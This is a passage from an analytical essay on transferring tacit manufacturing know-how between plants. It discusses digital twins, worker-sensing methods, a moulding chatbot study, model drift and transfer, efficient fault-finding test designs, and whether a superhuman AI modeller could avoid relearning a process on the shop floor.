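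INFICON's *Machine Learning for Process Time Prediction in Multi-Chamber Tools* describes a twin of this kind for chip plants. Software uses the start and end times of past jobs to predict how long each machine will take, and a scheduling program then decides what to run next based on the predictions. According to INFICON, which sells the system, the plant doesn't need new sensors.

A digital twin built only from timing data contains no information about what happens to the material. It would count the powder's overnight wait at the original insulator plant as wasted time and could recommend skipping it. Other twins simulate the physics, but they can include the effect of standing on the powder only if someone already knows about it. Even then, a model can predict one property well and another badly, as the physicists found with their sapphire crystals.

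### Recording a skilled worker

Machine logs miss most of what people do with their hands. A firm can record a skilled worker with cameras, motion sensors or force sensors, but each captures only part of the skill. The table uses the glazer at the insulator plant as its example.

| Recording | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The order of her steps and how the glaze runs off the paddle | How hard she presses, and anything her hands hide |
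| Motion sensors on her hands | Speed, angle and timing | The glaze's resistance and what she is looking at |
| Force sensors in the paddle | Pressure and the drag of the glaze | The glaze's appearance and her reason for stopping |

An instructor can train a novice by playing her recording beside the expert's and pointing out where they differ. A force reading is especially useful because it gives the novice a number to aim for, where the expert could only say "press gently". But she still has to practise until she can produce that force without watching the display.

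To train a robot to copy an expert, engineers record the sensor readings at each moment together with the expert's next movement. They train a neural network to predict the movement from the readings, and the robot carries out the predicted movements. Small errors can put the robot in positions that the expert was never in, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover. Engineers can fill some of these gaps by letting the robot try, correcting it by hand and adding the corrections to the training data. Recording only the best worker on a good day makes the problem worse, because she makes few mistakes to recover from.

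### A chatbot for plastic moulding

Firms can also combine what experts say and what machines do in one system. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *IM-Chat*, a chatbot for injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Experienced operators adjust the machine when the weather or the plastic changes, and many are retiring.

The researchers, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, interviewed moulding experts and combined their answers with standard troubleshooting charts and textbooks to make a table showing which settings to raise or lower for each defect, and in what order. IM-Chat can search this table, a 227-page machine manual and the internet. It can also run a model, trained on production data, that proposes 64 combinations of ten settings based on the temperature and humidity of the factory and the machine. A second model picks the combination most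 likely to produce a good part.

Moulding experts scored the answers of the chatbot, IM-Chat, from 0 to 10 for relevance and correctness. The test had 100 tasks that each needed one source or ordinary reasoning, and 60 combined tasks that needed the settings model plus another source. With GPT-4o, IM-Chat averaged 9.2 on the combined tasks that used the troubleshooting table, 7 on those that used the manual and 5.4 on those that used the internet. Two cheaper OpenAI models scored lower on all three kinds of combined task.

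The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the answers. On the 100 simpler tasks, its scores for its own answers correlated at −0.14 with the experts' scores, and on the combined tasks it rated the weakest of the three models highest. A firm that relied on automatic grading could therefore have chosen the wrong chatbot.

The experts graded written answers, so the scores don't show whether operators who use IM-Chat scrap fewer parts. The researchers had tested the settings model separately, but they didn't compare the chatbot with a printed copy of the table or a phone call to a retired operator. They also found that vague questions tended to get poor answers, which is a particular problem for novices.

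Commercial claims can be even harder to assess. In *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*, Saville (2026) says that his company's AI speeds up the programming of computer-controlled cutting machines in hundreds of American factories, but he doesn't say how much time it saves or give a baseline. He also says that the software took ten years to build and may never be complete, which suggests that this kind of know-how is slow to collect even for a firm that specializes in it.

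### What the plant must supply

All of these systems depend on data about the variables that matter. The KAIST team lists the properties of the plastic among the things that affect quality, but its settings model has no input for them. If a supplier delivers a slightly different plastic, the model's recommended settings will stay the same.

Models that predict quality also need outcomes to learn from. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that virtual metrology is best developed in high-volume processes, where data is plentiful. But even a busy plant may have few examples of failure. At a 95% yield, the insulator plant gets only five bad insulators for every hundred it starts, and the final test may not show which step spoiled them.

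The third requirement is variation, which a well-run plant tries to eliminate. If engineers fit a straight line between a setting and an outcome, the uncertainty in its slope is roughly

σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the scatter in the outcome from other causes, s is the standard deviation of the setting and n is the number of units. If a plant holds the setting ten times steadier, it needs 100 times as many units to estimate the effect equally well. Engineers can get the same information much faster by changing the setting on purpose.

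Automatic control can also make the records misleading. Suppose the film-deposition controller lengthens the deposition time by exactly enough to compensate whenever the machine slows down. The logs will contain times from 50 to 60 seconds and a constant thickness of 100 nanometres. A model trained only on those two columns would predict the same thickness for any deposition time, as if time had no effect.

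### Moving a model to another machine

A model can become unreliable over time even on the process it was trained on. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, using two datasets from an etching process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. They don't name the plant, though several of them work at Samsung. They trained models on the earliest quarter of the wafers and tested them on the last 60%. Four kinds of model that stayed fixed after training had R² scores between −0.66 and 0.04, so most did worse than guessing the average. A model that updated itself after each wafer scored 0.96 on the smaller dataset but only 0.21 on the larger one.

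The updates used each wafer's true measurement immediately after the model predicted it. A plant that measured every wafer that quickly would have much less need for virtual metrology. Most of the success on the smaller set also came from tracking recent errors. Without that part of the model, the score fell from 0.96 to −0.44. The researchers didn't compare their model with simply guessing that each wafer will match the last, which might also have done well.

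Moving a model to a different machine is harder still. In *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026) trained a model on one computer-controlled cutting machine and tested it on another without retraining. The model predicted sensor readings up to 16 seconds ahead, but the second machine had only 10 of the first machine's 17 types of reading. The model's R² on the second machine was about 0.01, which means it was barely more accurate than always predicting that machine's average. This is a slightly harsh measure, since the model had never been given that average. The model did predict better than assuming that readings would not change. The test involved only one pair of machines, from different public datasets, so a model might transfer better between two matched plants.

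Even matched plants may need adjustments, because chambers of the same machine can differ enough to need separate models. Gentner, Kyek and colleagues (2020) say in *Enhancing Scalability of Virtual Metrology* that developing one for every chamber in a plant is unsustainable. Engineers often retrain a model from another machine on local data, which usually takes fewer measurements than training one from scratch.

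A new plant may have little local data. *Energy-Efficient Prediction in Textile Manufacturing* (2026) warns that production lines often have different sensors, and that records from newly installed ones may not cover the full range of operating conditions. A receiving site can avoid the sensor mismatch by buying the donor's sensors along with its machines, but gaps in its records will remain until it has run its own process through enough shifts, seasons and batches of material.

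## Whether a superhuman modeller could skip relearning on the shop floor

The AI systems now used in factories need local data before they work well at a new plant. A superhuman modeller would need less, but people who have thought about very capable AI disagree about how much less. Some expect it to speed up physical production enormously, while others think it would have to learn on the job, as people do.

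### Sensors, trials and talk

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold even before robots can replace manual workers. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would monitor them, advise each one in real time and improve whole factories. The estimate combines a roughly twofold gain from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organizations and twofold from people moving out of desk jobs. Robots would then take over the manual work and build more robot factories. The number of robots might at first double in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note and say they aren't very confident in its methods.

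The estimate of a threefold gain is based on the gap between average firms and the most productive ones. It makes some allowance for the fact that AI can't quickly replace a firm's equipment. But part of the remaining gap may be due to know-how that the best firms themselves couldn't explain, and the estimate assumes that AI would find it.

The one-year doubling time is based on factories that already work. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten it mainly because AI would run the factories better. If a robot factory that could otherwise produce its own value in 12 months first had to raise its yield steadily from 40% to 94% over eight months, as in the insulator plant, it would need about 14 months. That delay would hardly weaken their argument, but a ramp like Northvolt's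 would stop the doubling. They do allow for learning from production, since they expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before robots become twice as easy to make.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, makes a similar proposal about sensors. He thinks the German firm Zeiss makes such good mirrors because its employees each know different tricks, some of which they don't notice themselves. He reasons that China would have stolen the method by now if anyone could write it down, but Zeiss's equipment and suppliers could also be hard to copy. He suggests that American rare-earth refiners could catch up with China by recording their workers with smart glasses and gloves, adding sensors to their plants, and letting AI propose many small experiments. American workers don't know the Chinese refiners' tricks, so the experiments would have to find what the recordings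 can't contain. Smith's proposal could be very valuable as a faster way to relearn a process, but it wouldn't let refiners skip relearning.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that such trials can ever be avoided. Designers try something, see it fail and change it, and he thinks no amount of intelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace this process. His evidence is the general experience of builders and tinkerers, and his claim is too strong. The sapphire physicists could calculate without trials how fast a crystal would vibrate, although they couldn't calculate the losses in the suspension that way. Even if some trials are unavoidable, a factory would benefit greatly from needing five instead of 500.

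Reed (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Goodhart Singularity*, which he warns contains "bombastic claims", by considering what data AI can learn from. He argues that AI gets good at tasks it can practise, and that most work has left behind plenty of commentary but no record of the steps. Training an AI on that commentary is like teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Even an AI that learns efficiently from a few examples needs some, so Reed thinks it must first work in the real economy. His argument applies better to factories that have only manuals, which are a kind of commentary, than to chip plants, whose machine logs are much closer to a record of the steps. Reed also relies on the difficulty of predicting what customers want, which doesn't apply to running a kiln.

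Harry Collins and Simon Thorne argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that scientists form their judgement mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and write things down later. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that challenged the design of their detectors. They decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of its author or the journal. Language models learn mostly from text, so they miss the conversations in which physicists pick up this kind of judgement.

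Collins and Thorne also gave 20 language models a familiar puzzle about choosing between boxes that hide a car and two goats, but set it after an apocalypse. Every model explained how to win the car, while all ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a goat might now be worth more. Collins and Thorne ran the test in April 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models. They expected models to improve once people had written about this version of the puzzle, but thought the models would then be borrowing human intelligence.

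Collins and Thorne concede that models may soon learn from speech as well. A factory could already put microphones in its control room if the staff agreed. But they argue that overhearing isn't enough, because a learner needs structured exposure of the kind an apprentice gets. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still felt he lacked a general training in physics. However, a factory gives a newcomer a check on its judgement that a scientific controversy often doesn't. If an AI misunderstands the operators and recommends the wrong kiln temperature, the insulators will crack and reveal the mistake.

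### What an AI would need for each kind of knowledge

An AI would need access to the plant or its records to uncover *concealed* knowledge. The insulator plant's kiln foreman hasn't told anyone that he runs a load of scrap after every shutdown, but the kiln's log would show an extra firing that produced nothing for sale, and a camera would show what was in the kiln. A clever enough AI might even infer the firing from the gas bill, if the owner shared it. But a firm that licenses its process to a competitor may hand over the recipe and keep the logs, and the AI couldn't read them without the firm's permission, however intelligent it was.

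To overcome *mismatched salience*, the modeller would need complete logs from both sites. Engineers compare the variables they think are important, while software can compare every logged variable. If both plants time-stamped every batch of powder, the software would detect that powder stood overnight only at the donor site. It would also detect hundreds of harmless differences, and someone would still have to find out which ones mattered.

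Capturing *ostensive* knowledge requires better sensors. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire sometimes hung the crystal on a thick greased thread first, which left a narrow band of grease for the finer thread they used next. When one measurement came out slightly low, a member of the team told Collins that the band had looked a little thin. He couldn't put the right amount of grease into words, but an instrument could measure the band's width and thickness, and after enough trials an AI could specify how much grease to use.

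Recording alone won't isolate *unrecognized* knowledge. A camera in the press room would capture the operators wiping their dies with an oily rag, along with the colour of their overalls and the station on the radio. If none of these ever varies, the recording can't show that only the rag matters. The receiving site could copy everything, or the AI could ask someone to try a clean rag and see whether the results change.

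*Uncognized* knowledge, which people acquire by imitation without ever knowing the rules, may be easier for AI to learn than philosophers expected, as long as somebody has recorded enough examples. Language is the standard example. Researchers spent decades looking for its rules with little success, and language models then learned to write fluently from examples. An AI that read years of kiln logs, and saw what the shift leader did after each entry, could probably learn what "kiln a bit lively" meant. For a manual skill such as glazing, it would need recordings of the worker's movements and the forces they applied, and then a robot to practise with.

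### The condition that never changed

Some questions have no answer in the donor site's records, however complete they are. The insulator plant's press room is dry because it stands next to the kiln. Suppose the room's humidity is always 30% and 5% of the blanks crack. A simple model of the cracking is

y = 5 + c × (h − 30)

where y is the percentage of blanks that crack, h is the humidity and c is the extra cracking for each extra point of humidity. In every record from the donor site, h is 30, so the last term is zero and c could be anything.

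Suppose the new press room has a humidity of 60%. If c is 0, humidity is harmless and 5% of the blanks will crack there. If c is 1, 35% will. Both values fit the donor's records perfectly and would fit another 20 years of the same records just as well, so a superhuman modeller could do no better than anyone else at choosing between them from those records.

The modeller would need information from somewhere else, and physical theory is the easiest source to use. It would know from the literature that moisture affects how powders flow and stick, so it would probably flag the humidity as a risk. Calculating c for this particular powder, binder and press would be much harder.

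Another plant might have data on damp press rooms. The data would help if that plant used similar powder and recorded the humidity, and if its owner was willing to share. Otherwise, the donor site could run a humidifier in its press room for a day and count the cracks. The experiment is easy, but somebody has to think of it and accept a day of bad blanks.

In a real factory, the humidity would occasionally change by accident. For example, the press room might become damp while the kiln was stopped for repairs. A cheap sensor would then give the modeller a few hours of informative data, which is a good reason to install sensors before anyone knows which measurements will be useful. But the repair might also change other things, such as the room's temperature.

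Adding the receiving site's records doesn't solve the problem either. They supply a second value of h, but the powder, the presses and the operators all changed at the same time. The modeller would know that the new plant was worse, but not which of the many possible reasons explained it.

### Sixty-four differences

Suppose a chip plant receiving a process differs from the donor plant in 64 ways, and exactly one of the differences is ruining its yield. Engineers can match the donor plant on any combination of the 64, and each test shows clearly whether the yield recovers. A wafer takes 12 weeks to go through the line.

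The modeller numbers the differences from 0 to 63 and writes each number as six binary digits. In the first test, engineers restore every difference whose first digit is 1. In the second, they restore every difference whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the yield recovers in the first, third and fourth tests only, the cause is number 101100, which is 44 in ordinary notation. Six tests can have

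2⁶ = 64

different sets of results, one for each suspect. No test depends on the result of another, so all six can run in the same 12 weeks.

If all six tests fail, the cause is either difference 0 or something not on the list. A seventh test that restores all 64 differences would show which. If that test fails too, the modeller has to look for a difference that nobody has listed.

Now suppose the fault appears only when two of the differences occur together. For example, a longer hose may be harmless except with a new type of pump. The number of possible pairs is

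64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016

Ten tests can produce only 1,024 different sets of results, so any method that always finds the pair needs at least 11 tests, which can produce 2,048. This minimum applies however intelligent the designer is, unless it already has reason to suspect certain pairs. If all the tests must run at once, the designer will usually need more, because it can't use the results of one test to choose the next. If each test restores a random 30% of the differences, 20 tests will identify the right pair about nine times in ten.

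| Cause | Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One difference | Restore one at a time, in sequence | Up to 63 | Up to 756 weeks |
| One difference | Halve the list each time, in sequence | 6 | 72 weeks |
| One difference | Six binary tests at once | 6 | 12 weeks |
| Two together | Best possible sequence | At least 11 | At least 132 weeks |
| Two together | Random combinations at once | About 20 | 12 weeks, with about a 90% chance of success |

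Good test design reduces more than 14 years of tests to 12 weeks but doesn't require superhuman intelligence. An ordinary statistician could plan the binary tests, and a firm with enough spare capacity could instead run 64 batches at once, each restoring one of the differences.

A superhuman modeller would have a bigger advantage in shortening the list of suspected causes. If it could use physics to rule out 56 of the 64, three tests would be enough for the remaining eight, but they would still take 12 weeks. Even if the modeller guessed the cause correctly and the firm trusted it completely, the first good chips would come off the line 12 weeks later.

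Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait. If the fault leaves a film too thin, they can measure the film straight after that step instead of waiting for a finished chip. The modeller might be very good at finding such early signs, but it couldn't do this for a fault that appears only in the final test or after months of use. Real tests are also noisy, so each combination would need enough wafers to distinguish a real recovery from luck.

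### Finding Fogbank's impurity sooner

The engineers who restarted Fogbank production also had to find a harmful difference between the old process and the new one. Modern cleaning removed an impurity that the process needed. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, they had only a tentative process by March 2007, about seven years into the restart.

A superhuman modeller probably couldn't have discovered the impurity's role just by reading the old records. The amount of impurity may have varied between the original batches, which could have helped reveal its effect, but nobody had measured it. The modeller would have seen failures without the impurity levels that explained them. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016) also describes the production documents as lost or incomplete.

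Stored samples could have helped in two ways. Comparing the trace impurities in the old and new feed would have produced a list of differences that included the missing impurity, though the list might have been long. Comparing old and new samples of the finished material could have shown that their structures differed, which would have given an early warning without identifying the cause.

The most direct approach was a trial on the pilot line. The modeller could have listed every known change from the old process and asked engineers to make batches with different combinations of the old steps restored. With 64 changes and clear results, seven batches would have been enough to show that the cleaning mattered. The trial would have required a usable description of the old cleaning method and tests sensitive enough to reveal the fault in the pilot batches.

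Without that description, the modeller could have asked for batches made from feed of several different purities. It would have needed a reason to suspect that purer feed gave worse results, but there are well-known cases where impurities are useful. Chipmakers, for example, add them to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. A well-read AI should at least have considered the possibility, and a human chemist with enough time might have too.

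If engineers had already found the impurity on the pilot line, they might have avoided much of the two years the new plant spent relearning the process, delivered the first refurbished warhead on time and saved most of the extra $69 million.

However, better modelling couldn't have opened the plant earlier or fixed the management failures that the government's auditors blamed for most of the delay. The pilot line lost its funding in 2003, so if an AI had asked for seven batches then, someone would have had to pay for them.

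### Skill that can be copied

Davidson and Hadshar point out that once developers have trained one capable AI, they can run millions of copies of it. Glasgow had to wait for a Moscow physicist to visit, and Los Alamos relied partly on a man who had worked at Rocky Flats decades earlier. If a robot had their skills, its owner could send them to another plant as a file. The skills also wouldn't be lost when someone retired, so λ in the model of organizational forgetting would be 1 for whatever the file contained. This is the best reason to think that AI could change how know-how moves between factories.

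The sapphire measurements show that such a file might leave out differences in material. The Glasgow physicists correctly copied their Moscow visitor's trick of greasing the thread by rubbing it behind the ear, but they found that the result depended on whose skin grease they used. Some people's grease worked reliably, other people's worked only sometimes, and a few people had skin too dry to use at all.

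Changing the thread caused similar trouble. Fine tungsten wire could give a Q up to twice as high as silk, but it needed exactly the right polish and a very well-made clamp. The leader of the Glasgow team thought silk was more forgiving because it compressed slightly in the clamp. A robot that had mastered the procedure with silk would therefore still have needed practice with tungsten, even though most of the procedure was the same.

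A made-up example shows how much copying could save. Suppose a process takes 1,000 trial batches to master at the first plant. Of these, 900 teach lessons that apply everywhere, while 100 deal with that plant's own machines and materials. Ten plants that start from scratch would need 10,000 batches in total. Ten plants that share one AI's experience would need

900 + (10 × 100) = 1,900

This saves 81%, but every new plant still has to run its own 100 batches. The result depends on the invented split between general and local lessons. If 900 of the 1,000 were local, sharing would save only 9%. Bouaziz and colleagues' tests of their model on two cutting machines suggest that the local share can be large, although the machines also had different sensors.

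A stored skill can become out of date even if nobody forgets it. Suppose the insulator plant closes for ten years and its robots remember the glazing process perfectly. When it reopens, the clay comes from a different pit and the kiln has new burners. The robots' skill fits the old materials, which nobody can buy any more, so they would need a way to detect the change and some scrap insulators to practise on.

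Copies of the modeller working in many plants would encounter different powders, presses and weather. Together they could learn the effects of conditions that never change at any one site, which a single expert can't do. If the sites differed in 64 ways, each with a separate effect, the copies would need records from at least 65 sites to estimate all the effects, even if the data had no noise. An owner that made all its plants identical would lose this advantage, and one that kept its data from competitors would limit it. A firm moving a process for the first time has only the donor site and the receiving site to learn from.
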